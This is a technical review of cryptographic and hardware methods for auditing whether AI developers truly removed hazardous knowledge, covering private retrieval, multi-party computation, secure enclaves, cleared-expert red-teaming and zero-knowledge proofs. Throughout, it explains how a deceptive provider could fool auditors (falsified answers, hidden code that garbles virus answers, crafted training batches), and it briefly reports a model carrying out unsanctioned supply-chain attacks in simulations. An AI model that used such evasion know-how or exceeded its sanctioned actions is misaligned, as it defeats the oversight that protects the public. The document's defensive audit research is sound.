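A company that can see what an auditor is checking can clean up just that part. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a 2025 Reuters report. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public advertising library for scam advertisements. Meta worked out which keywords the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted what came up.

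Their protocol, R²esPIR, prevents this with private information retrieval, a way of reading one entry in a database without revealing which. Suppose the developer holds answers $d_1, \dots, d_N$ and the auditor wants $d_j$. She writes a list of numbers $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in which $b_j$ is 1 and all the others are 0, encrypts each number and sends the list. The encryption allows arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted, so the developer can multiply each one by the matching answer and add up the results:

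$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Enc}(b_i)\,d_i = \text{Enc}(d_j)$$

The zeros cancel every answer except the one the auditor wants, and only she can decrypt it. The developer can't tell which of the encrypted numbers are zeros. The real system arranges the answers in a grid, so the auditor sends one encrypted number per column instead of one per answer.

The developer and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate questions. The developer runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the answers without revealing them. The auditor then draws a random sample of the questions and retrieves their answers. She can verify that these are the answers the developer committed to, so the developer cannot tailor them to her sample or change them later.

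Retrieval takes little time or bandwidth. In Godinot and colleagues' measurements, which used yes-or-no answers, reading from a 128-mebibyte database took 28 milliseconds and about 290 kibibytes of traffic. Written answers are longer, but ten thousand of them at 2,000 characters each would come to about 20 megabytes, so size should not be an obstacle.

The developer could still lie about the whole candidate set. To catch this, the auditor includes canaries, questions for which she already knows the model's real output. If the developer falsifies *m* of *N* answers, and a canary escapes its notice with probability *q*, then *k* canaries expose the manipulation with probability

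$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

Godinot and colleagues designed the protocol for fairness audits, which compare how often a model gives a favourable result to different groups. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, they calculated how many answers a provider would need to falsify to hide half of a racial gap. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it would have to falsify 39 answers (2.8%). With R²esPIR and 2,778 candidates, it would have to falsify 156 (5.6%), because it must leave a margin for random variation in which cases are drawn. The chance of detecting the falsification with 50 canaries rises from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech data set in which one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

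### When the candidate questions are hazardous

In a fairness audit, both sides can usually read the whole candidate set without much harm. In an audit of hazardous knowledge, the set would contain many questions about weapons, more than an ordinary audit needs, because the sampled questions have to be hidden among the others. Adding harmless questions would not help, because a developer can easily tell a question about making a virus more transmissible from one about mitochondria, and can falsify only the answer to the first. The candidates would have to be about equally sensitive and still safe to show the developer, which probably means questions at WMDP's level.

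The developer also has to record its model's answer to every candidate question. If the unlearning failed, that file will contain many correct answers and will itself need protection. The protocol's main attraction here may be that the auditor reads only her sample, so she sees much less of this material than she would if she received the whole file.

Hiding the sample deters lying less than in a fairness audit, where a provider that wants to look fair must adjust its answers until the rates for two groups roughly match. A developer that wants its model to look ignorant can replace every correct answer in the candidate set with a wrong one, and no choice of sample will reveal that, so the auditor has to rely on canaries. Suppose the model still knows a tenth of the answers and the developer falsifies all of those. With *q* = 0.8, the value Godinot and colleagues use, the auditor would catch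 the developer with a probability of 34% using five canaries and over 98% using 50. To get the real outputs, the auditor could question the deployed model as an ordinary customer, but a commercial service may well block those questions.

### Computing on questions that nobody else can read

Godinot and colleagues say that a stronger protocol would run the model on encrypted questions, which would remove the need for a shared candidate set. Secure multi-party computation can do this by letting several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other.

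In a common two-party version, each secret number *x* becomes two shares,

$$x = x_1 + x_2 \pmod{2^n}$$

where $x_1$ is random. Either share alone looks like noise. The developer's computer holds one share of every number and the custodian's holds the other, both for the weights and for the questions. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange masked messages, and some steps in a language model, such as turning scores into probabilities, require many exchanges. At the end, the parties combine only the shares of the result, which can be as little as the number of correct answers.

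For a small model, this is slow but possible. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a test that involves predicting the last word of a passage, and it took 12.3 seconds per passage, compared with 0.05 seconds without encryption. The full test of 5,153 passages required about 199 terabytes of communication, or 39 gigabytes per passage. At that rate, WMDP's 1,273 biology questions would take a little over four hours and 49 terabytes, if each is about as long as a passage and needs only one step to answer. A written answer of 200 tokens would take about 200 steps, or 41 minutes.

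Larger models are much harder. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for encrypted inference. The largest model that anyone had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024. They also projected the time per generated token for larger models. The table compares three multi-party systems with NEXUS, which computes directly on encrypted data:

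| System | 7–13 billion parameters, published | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, without preparation | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, in batches of 32 | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |

The systems rest on different assumptions, so the rows are not a fair ranking. PUMA, for instance, uses three computers, and its figures exclude the time to read the prompt. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

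SIGMA looks fast because its figures omit the preparation time. For each query to a 70-billion-parameter model, a trusted dealer must generate about 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys, and Das and colleagues estimate that sending them takes about 20 minutes on a fast local network. A test of 900 multiple-choice questions, enough to narrow the margin of error to three points, would take about 29 hours to compute and about 12 days to deliver the keys. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduces SIGMA's computing time by 19% to 33% on small models, but a similar reduction here would shorten the total only slightly.

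Most of these systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol. A dishonest developer could load the weights of a model with less hazardous knowledge, and the custodian would see only meaningless shares. And if the computation releases only a score, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused a question, produced gibberish or lacked the knowledge to answer.

The methods differ in who learns what:

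| Method | Questions | Correct answers | Model's outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashmark | Everyone | The experts, and anyone who guesses right | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |
| Answer key on the owner's server | The owner and the tester | The owner | The tester and the owner | The tester and the owner |
| Private test through an API | The evaluator and the developer | The evaluator | The evaluator and the developer | The evaluator |
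| R²esPIR, adapted to knowledge | Both sides know the candidates, only the auditor knows the sample | The auditor | The developer has all, the auditor her sample | The auditor |
| Multi-party computation | The custodian | The custodian | Nobody, if only the score comes out | Whoever the parties choose |

### Checking a test that the auditor hasn't read

If only the custodian can read the questions, the auditor has to worry that they are poor or irrelevant. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's owner commit to each question and its answer separately. The auditor picks some at random, and the owner opens those commitments. If a share α of the questions is good, a random sample of κ questions will all be good with a probability of about

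$$\alpha^{\kappa}$$

For α = 0.95 and κ = 100, this probability is 0.006, so an auditor who finds 100 good questions in a row can be fairly sure that at least 95% of the test is good. If she may read only 20, the probability is 0.36, and she learns little. If the test is hazardous, the reader must have permission to see 100 of the actual questions and answers. The custodian must also prove that it tested the model on the same committed questions, because otherwise it could show the auditor a good test and run a poor one.

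This kind of sampling can't reveal what the custodian left out. For example, a test could have excellent questions on reverse genetics but none on making a virus more transmissible. To notice this gap, the auditor would need at least a list of the subjects and the number of questions on each, which the custodian may also consider sensitive.

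## Audits run in sealed computing environments and by cleared staff

Multi-party computation can hide both the weights and the questions, but a small model would need about 41 minutes to write one answer. A secure enclave is much faster because the model inside it works on readable data, which the chip hides from everyone outside. In an older alternative, the custodian keeps the questions in a guarded facility, where experts with security clearances test the model.

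### How an enclave audit works

Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's memory with it and destroys it when the enclave stops.

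Suppose a developer supplies the weights *M* and a custodian supplies questions with reference answers, *Q*. The audit then has five steps:

1. The parties agree on a test program, which fixes how the model receives the questions, how to grade its answers and what to release. While writing it, each side can work with a mock version of the other's material, such as harmless questions in the right format.
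2. One party starts an enclave with this program. As host, it can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report called an attestation. The report contains a hash of the software, the enclave's public key *pk* and a random number *r* that the party checking the report has just chosen:

$$A = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{software}),\ pk,\ r\big)$$

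4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects for the agreed software. The random number rules out an old report. If everything matches, the party uses *pk* to send its input in encrypted form.
5. The program runs, the agreed result *R* comes out, and the host shuts the enclave down.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add a signed statement at the end, which the enclave publishes in a public log:

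$$A_R = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{software}),\ H(M),\ H(Q),\ R\big)$$

The design ties the audit result to one exact set of weights and one test without revealing either. The developer then serves its customers from another enclave, which hashes the weights it loads and stops if they differ from the audited ones. This check would prevent a developer from showing the auditor one model and deploying another.

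### What each side still has to trust

Every party to the audit has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the guarantee would require the cloud provider and the manufacturer to collude, as long as the chip's secrets are not exposed. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so the parties have to rely on the manufacturer's claims about them. Researchers have repeatedly published weaknesses in the isolation and attestation of commercial enclaves. A party can refuse to use a chip with outdated firmware, but this does not help a custodian whose data has already leaked.

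Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. They acknowledge that a single broken enclave would then expose the data. For questions about weapons, this risk seems to outweigh the benefit, because a leak is permanent, while a later audit can correct a false result.

The parties also have to trust the code, since an enclave will run even a program that copies the questions out. A hash is useful for identifying a program only if someone can rebuild the program from its source code and get an identical file. Developers may not want to show all the code that runs their model, so Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

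This protects the questions, but the test can still be rigged. Hidden code that uses only approved arithmetic could recognise questions about viruses and garble the answers, so the model would appear to lack the knowledge even though the attestation was valid. An auditor checking for removal should therefore insist on reading all the code between the weights and the answers. This is easier if the model's design is public because, as Schnabl and colleagues note, only the weights then need to stay secret.

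Google's pilot with Gemini fell short of the full design in other ways besides the code that AVERI could not inspect. Outsiders could not exactly reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report that helped certify the cloud as secure. AVERI accepted this for its safety prompts, but a custodian of weapons data would probably want a host with no stake in the result.

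Finally, the audit depends on trusting the rule for what may leave the enclave. A score out of 900 has 901 possible values, which is less than ten bits of information, so it can hardly reveal a question. Written answers can reveal one because a model often repeats the question, and if the unlearning failed, the answers are themselves hazardous. The developer also needs a strict rule, since a program that released the model's internal numbers could reveal part of the weights.

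As with multi-party computation, a single score can give auditors too little information. When Schnabl and colleagues gave a small model a general exam in an enclave, it scored 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding the roughly one in ten answers that the grading program could not read. The parties could agree to release separate counts of wrong answers, refusals and unreadable answers, which would reveal little more about the questions.

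### Four working systems

Weng, Yao and colleagues built an enclave system that trains a model, deletes a record and proves that it did so (*Proof of Unlearning*, 2022). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The table compares these two with Schnabl and colleagues' system and the Gemini pilot.

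| System | Hardware | Model | Data | Speed or overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Intel SGX | Two-layer classifier, about 77,000 weights | 56,073 purchase records | About 3 MB of extra storage |
| 2024 pilot | NVIDIA H100 and AMD SEV-SNP, on Microsoft Azure | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology data set | 71 seconds to transfer and run |
| Schnabl and colleagues | AWS Nitro, four processor cores | Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to 4 bits | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU |
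| Gemini pilot | NVIDIA H100 and Intel TDX, on Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused safety prompts | Under 5%, a figure taken from NVIDIA |

Schnabl and colleagues' system is slow mainly because it runs on ordinary processors instead of a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, about 48 times as much. Their headline figure of 21.7 compares processors without an enclave to a GPU. Even so, generating 900 written answers of 200 tokens each in the enclave would take about 27 hours and cost about $10. Multi-party computation would take nearly 26 days to do the same job on a model of similar size.

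The hardware's limited memory matters more for an unlearning audit than its speed. To fit the model in memory, Schnabl and colleagues rounded each weight to four bits. In their protocol, an enclave does this rounding and certifies which full model the rounded one came from. The protocol then treats an audit of the rounded model as a valid approximation of an audit of the full one. That may be reasonable for many safety tests, but it is risky for unlearning because small changes to the weights can bring knowledge back, as brief retraining did with the RMU model. An auditor should test the exact weights that customers will use.

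Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of the slowdown, at least for models that fit on a single GPU. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, pointed out that mutually confidential evaluations had so far involved only a small language model and would need to become significantly more efficient to work for frontier systems. The Gemini pilot, announced in August, used a commercial model, but it was one of Google's lighter models and ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues name encrypted multi-GPU clusters as their next step.

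The human steps took much longer than the computation. In the 2024 pilot, preparing and approving the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, and just over one of those minutes went to transfer and computation. The model and the data were both public stand-ins, and OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot protected no actual secrets. After the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues again named legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

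The Gemini pilot produced no public findings about the model's knowledge. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. Neither evaluation tested whether unlearning had removed any knowledge from a model, and neither did the 2024 pilot or the work of Schnabl and colleagues.

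### Running the unlearning in an enclave

Weng and colleagues designed a system to prove to a data owner that a company had deleted their data from a model. It uses SISA, training a chain of models on successive slices of each shard of the training data. An enclave keeps a compact index of the records used and signs a hash of the trained model. When the owner requests a deletion, the enclave removes the record from the index, discards every model in the chain that the record could have influenced, retrains them on the remaining data and signs the new final model. A signature on a later prediction shows that the prediction came from that model.

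Deleting a single record made no clear difference to the classifier's accuracy, which was about 95%, so testing its answers would probably not have revealed whether the company had complied. The signatures would reveal this if, as Weng and colleagues assume, the chip is sound and the programs in the enclave have no bugs. They also propose a second enclave that monitors the first and keeps a log for regulators who, like an auditor barred from seeing the forget set, have no access to the data.

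Llama 3.1 8B has about 100,000 times as many weights as their classifier, and nobody can apply SISA to it now that it has been trained. The same idea could still work for a method such as RMU. An enclave would take the developer's original weights and the custodian's forget set, run the agreed update, return the new weights encrypted to the developer, and sign a statement linking the hashes of everything involved. Schnabl and colleagues mention that the preparation step they use for rounding could cover fine-tuning, and RMU is a form of fine-tuning.

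A second enclave could then test the model whose weights match that hash. The signed update would support the procedure claim, and the test score would be evidence about the outcome claim for the same weights. But the signature on the update would not show whether the forget set was adequate, since it would be just as valid if the custodian had supplied irrelevant text. The same limitation applies to *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), which uses cryptographic proofs in place of a trusted chip.

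### Nuclear testing with cleared experts

Some knowledge is so closely guarded that a company can't easily write a test of it, let alone grade the answers. Anthropic says this is why it works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude, trying to make it give out dangerous information. Axios (2024), in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, reported that they started with Claude 3 Sonnet and would move on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

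Much less is public about the results. Firstpost noted in 2024 that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous. According to Anthropic, the list was written at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it. Anthropic and its government partners used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign, which was right 96% of the time in preliminary testing. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that the developers wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to validate the classifier, and that the NNSA checked whether it had sorted them correctly.

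The public therefore has a figure for how well the filter sorts conversations, but none for how much Claude could have told someone designing a weapon. The filter does not change the model's weights, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention unlearning. Still, the NNSA turned what its cleared staff knew into a list it could share with a private company, and in an unlearning audit a custodian might likewise give a developer a declassified outline of what the model should unlearn.

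### Restricted testing by the UK and US institutes

Anthropic has also given its models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Anthropic says the testers received versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with descriptions of the safeguards, lists of forbidden requests and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The UK institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The testers were looking for ways around the safeguards, so this was not a test of unlearning either.

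The access is close to what an unlearning audit would need. If a filter blocks dangerous questions, an expert can't tell whether the model behind it could answer them, so she has to test the version without filters. She would also need the model from before the unlearning. If that model answers her questions and the new one doesn't, the new model's failure is probably not due to the questions themselves.

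Auditors with restricted access can still publish their findings. CEPA, a policy research organisation, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week of the model being judged too dangerous to release. In September 2026 the institute also published its finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Both findings concern cyberattacks, where a tester can say that a model succeeded without explaining how. Testers might be able to report biology results in a similar way, for example by stating that a model answered 12 of 200 restricted questions, but not which ones.

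A government laboratory can also leak information. On 1 October 2026, the institute posted an update on recent security changes to its frontier model evaluations and the remaining work.

### Comparing hardware with people

Experts judge open-ended answers better than a program, which can easily mark multiple-choice questions but can't easily spot the one wrong detail that ruins a piece of laboratory advice. The parties could put a second language model in the enclave as a grader, but it would have to know the hazardous subject well, so it would be another dangerous model to protect. If only the score left the enclave, nobody could check the grading for mistakes. AVERI's staff graded the Gemini answers themselves, but graders would need clearances to assess answers about weapons.

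An expert can also follow up, which a fixed list of questions can't do. If a model gives half an answer, she can ask for the rest in another way, or notice that a vague reply contains the one hint a beginner would need. But the result then depends on her skill and how long she spends, and when she fails to get an answer, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or she asked badly.

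An enclave makes an audit much easier to repeat, since the hashes show that the program, questions and weights are unchanged. The scores may still vary slightly if the model chooses its words at random, as Schnabl and colleagues found, but the parties can fix the random numbers in advance. Two teams of experts will rarely ask the same questions. They can record their questions and reuse them, but then they can't follow up on the model's answers.

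The public can't easily check either route. Anyone can verify an enclave's signature, but it certifies a score on questions the public can't read, using methods few people understand. With a classified test, the public has to trust a government. CEPA reports that governments around the world do not want to rely on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments, and a foreign buyer of an American model may well feel the same. The auditor's independence matters on either route. In the Gemini case, MINT Research quotes AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, as saying the organisation took no payment for the work.

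The two routes can also work together. Cleared experts could question an unlearned model for a few weeks, turn the questions that worked into a fixed test and grade the first round of answers by hand. An enclave could then run the same test on each new version of the model, and the experts would return when a score rose or the developer changed its method. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect such evaluations to matter particularly in cybersecurity and when government bodies run them. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data, and it plans to use the results to inform voluntary standards.

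## Proving that the update was run on a committed, hidden data set

An enclave can sign a statement that a developer ran the agreed unlearning on the custodian's data, but everyone who relies on the signature has to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof supports the same claim with cryptography alone. The auditor checks the proof on her own computer and sees neither the data nor the weights. Before the proof is made, commitments have to fix which data and weights it covers.

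### Commitments and hash trees

The simplest commitment uses a hash function. The custodian joins a document *d* to a long random string *r* and publishes

$$c = H(d, r)$$

The custodian opens the commitment by revealing *d* and *r*, so that anyone can recompute the hash. A commitment needs two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) calls hiding and binding. Hiding means that *c* reveals nothing about the document, and binding means that nobody can feasibly find a second document that opens the same *c*.

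The random string is secret, unlike the salt in a hashmark, which everyone can read. An attacker therefore can't hash every paper in the biomedical literature to see which ones the custodian chose.

A hash tree commits to many documents with one short value. Suppose the custodian has four documents and hashes each with its own random string to get $h_1$ to $h_4$. It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the results together:

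$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34})$$

The custodian publishes only the root. If the auditor later asks for the third document, the custodian sends her $d_3$, $r_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. She hashes the document to get $h_3$, combines that with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the root. If the custodian has changed a single letter of the document, the two won't match. She learns nothing about the other three documents.

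The proof that a document belongs to the tree is short even for large sets. For the WMDP biology corpus, which has roughly 24,500 rows, the proof takes 15 hashes, or 480 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The custodian should publish the number of documents along with the root, because an auditor needs that number to sample the documents.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who knows some secret values, and a verifier, who doesn't. Take the original weights *M*, the forget set *F*, the agreed unlearning update *U* with its settings *s*, and the new weights *M*′. The auditor sees the settings and three commitments, one each to *M*, *F* and *M*′. The prover shows that it knows contents for these commitments such that

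$$M' = U(M, F, s)$$

In a sound proof system, a prover cannot feasibly get a false statement accepted. If the system is also zero-knowledge, the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

To build the proof, the prover rewrites the whole computation as simple equations. Consider a model with a single weight *w*, which predicts *wx* for an input *x* whose correct output is *y*. One training step that reduces half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, comes to three equations:

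$$a = w \cdot x, \qquad g = (a - y) \cdot x, \qquad w' = w - 0.1\,g$$

With *w* = 2, *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, these equations give *a* = 6, *g* = 3 and *w*′ = 1.7. A developer who skipped the step and kept *w*′ = 2 would violate the third equation. The prover doesn't send these numbers. Roughly speaking, it encodes them in polynomials, and the verifier checks a relation between the polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so even one false equation almost certainly makes the check fail. Random masking keeps the checked values from revealing the secrets.

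The computation needed for the proof depends on the number of equations. Every multiplication in the update adds at least one equation, as does every step of hashing the data and the weights. The proof's arithmetic uses whole numbers, so the prover must round the weights to a fixed number of digits.

The prover has to know all the secret values, which is a problem when the developer holds the weights and the custodian holds the forget set. Either one of them has to give its secret to the other, or they have to build the proof jointly by multi-party computation, which adds overhead. A zero-knowledge proof hides the data from the auditor but does not by itself hide it from the developer.

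### A protocol for provable deletion

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues worked out such a protocol for privacy requests in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*. They assume that the company would rather not delete anything, either to save computing costs or because the model would get worse. The company and its users first agree on how to initialise, train and unlearn, including the settings and random seeds. The company then keeps two lists of hashed records: *D*, the records it trains on, and *U*, the records it has unlearned. After each change it publishes a commitment to the model, the training state and both lists. The protocol then runs as follows:

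1. The company proves that it set up the model as agreed and that both lists are empty.
2. When it adds data, it proves that it ran the agreed training on the new records and that none of them is in *U*.
3. When users request deletion, it moves their records from *D* to *U*, runs the agreed unlearning and proves that the new commitment is the result.
4. It gives each of these users a short proof that her record is in *U*.

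*D* and *U* never share a record, so a record in *U* is absent from the new training set. *U* is a hash chain, in which each value is the hash of the previous value and the next record. The company can only append to the chain, so it can't secretly remove a record and later train on it again. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that to do so, a company would have to break the hash function or the proof system. Someone has to check the proof for every update, including those that add data, but one trusted auditor can do this for all users.

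They tested the protocol on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. The model was a linear regression with ten inputs, trained on 100 records, of which the company then had to unlearn ten:

| Unlearning method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the records | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting the updates that the records caused | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
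| Brief training to raise the error on the records | 53 s | 20 s |

The last method is the closest to RMU, which also trains briefly on the forget set. Proving it takes little computation because the work depends on the size of the forget set rather than the training data. But proofs of training grow quickly with the size of the model. For a neural network with only four hidden neurons and about 50 weights, the proof took over 24 minutes.

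The guarantee of absence is weaker for hazardous knowledge than for personal data. The protocol compares hashes, so it treats two copies of a record with different identifiers as different records. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that a company could delete a record and add it again under a fake user's name, and they leave this problem open. A virology paper may be in the training data as a PDF, a web page and a passage in a review article, and deleting one leaves the others. If the forget set was never in the training data, the company has no records to prove deleted, so only the proof of correct execution is useful.

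*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also proves deletion by retraining, but it adds a hidden table of bits to the proof of training, with one bit for each piece of data. Setting a bit to zero blanks out that piece in every training step. The company commits to the new table, retrains and proves the run with the same equations as before. The bits can cover whole records, single features such as the pixels that show a gun, or class labels such as "gun". An outsider can't tell which records the company unlearned, or even how many. A custodian might like to hide the number, but an auditor who wants to sample the forget set would still need to know its size.

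### Replacing training with a formula

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) applies proofs to much larger models by avoiding training altogether. In its setting, a company has sent a model to customers' phones, and each phone has adapted its copy to private data. The company wants some knowledge removed from every copy, and each phone has to prove, without revealing its weights, that the knowledge was removed.

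The company holds the forget set and gives each weight $\theta_i$ of the original model a score:

$$S_i = -g_i\,\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_i\,\theta_i^2$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the model's error on the forget set with respect to that weight, and $C_i$ approximates the curvature. The score estimates how much the error would rise if the weight were zero. The company publishes a list of the highest-scoring weights, called a mask. Each phone sets those weights to zero and adjusts the others to preserve performance on its owner's task as far as possible. The best adjustment solves a set of linear equations. The phone solves them outside the proof, and the proof only has to check by substitution that the solution is correct, which takes far less computation than solving them inside it.

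The main test used a vision transformer, an image classifier with about 86 million weights, and a forget set of 33,600 images. Zeroing 4% of the weights in certain layers and adjusting the rest cut accuracy on the forgotten kind of image from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost the same as retraining (50.1%). Accuracy on the owner's task went from 81.0% to 80.9%. The proof took about two hours to make on a machine with 32 virtual processors, and 10 minutes to check. It needed 0.7 gigabytes of memory and was about 400 megabytes in size. Maheri and colleagues estimate that a proof of full retraining would have taken 25 million hours, or over 2,800 years.

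The method was also tested on OPT-125M, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, using a forget set of code in the language Scala. Accuracy on Scala fell only from 65.3% to 61.8%, because the model had other Scala code to learn from. Retraining without the forget set gave nearly the same result, 61.5%. Accuracy on the owner's task, code in the language Rust, fell from 77.4% to 75.6%. The two-hour proof was for the vision model, not OPT-125M.

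Since the proof doesn't use the forget set, a custodian could compute the mask and send it to the developer, who would then never handle the hazardous data. The custodian would need the original weights to compute the mask. The larger weakness is that nothing connects the mask to the forget set, so a list of weights picked at random would lead to an equally valid proof. Maheri and colleagues state that their proof certifies the procedure and that only testing can show whether the model has forgotten.

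### The distance to frontier models

Researchers have built proof systems for larger language models, but these prove much less than a whole training run. ZKML and zkLLM prove that a committed model produced a given output. VeriLoRA proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang collected the figures in the table for their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

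| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One output | GPT-2, 81 million weights | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on a small batch | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |

If an unlearning update took 1,000 steps and each took as long to prove as a VeriLoRA step, the proof for a model with 13 billion weights would take about 69 hours on one graphics processor. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, is about 31 times as large. If proving time grew in proportion to size, the same update would take about 90 days of processor time, which the developer could spread over many machines by proving different steps on each. That would be slow but affordable. Proportional growth is an assumption, though, and no system in the comparison handles a model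 with more than 13 billion weights.

Proving the original training run is much further from being practical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing techniques would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, so the proof for a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion. An unlearning audit can probably do without it. A privacy auditor has to know that a person's record was used to train the model, but an auditor of hazardous knowledge can test whether the original model answers dangerous questions.

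Existing systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place. Graphics processors round at every step, so their results depend on the order of operations, whereas the proof systems use exact arithmetic on fixed-precision numbers. A proof about the fixed-precision weights doesn't cover weights that graphics processors computed separately, so the developer would have to deploy the fixed-precision ones. Even a small difference could matter, because small changes to an unlearned model's weights can bring knowledge back (see the section on enclaves).

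Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to remove both obstacles by proving only a sample of the steps. During training, the developer would publish hash-tree roots of its intermediate results, and a device on the network would record the traffic between machines. The auditor would then choose steps at random. The developer would repeat each one and prove, using the graphics processors' own rounding, that the results match the committed ones. The researchers estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. They list thirteen open problems, and nobody has yet measured whether the design meets its targets. The design doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word and include several of the largest models.

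Sampling suits a long training run better than a short unlearning update. A developer could run 1,000 honest unlearning steps and then restore the old weights in a single false step. An auditor who checks 100 steps at random would catch the false step only about 10% of the time. Because the update has so few steps, she should insist on a proof of every one.

### How a valid proof can mislead

An auditor can't replace the proof by inspecting the model's weights, because different training data can lead to the same weights. Training usually averages the updates from a small batch of records. Suppose a forbidden record would move a weight by 4 and a permitted one would move it by 1, for an average of 2.5. Two permitted records that would move it by 2 and 3 give the same average, so anyone who sees only the result can't tell which pair the developer used. Wang and colleagues trace this idea to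 Shumailov and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that different data sets can produce similar or even identical updates, and to Thudi and colleagues, who turned it into an attack in 2022. This ambiguity is the main reason Eisenhofer and colleagues ask the company to prove what it ran.

The same trick can defeat the proof. According to Maheri and colleagues' account of Zhang and colleagues (2024), a company that has to retrain without certain records can pick batches of permitted records whose updates imitate those from the forbidden ones. Every step is then correct training on permitted data, and the proof is genuine, but the model ends up much like the original. The attack depends on the company choosing its own batches.

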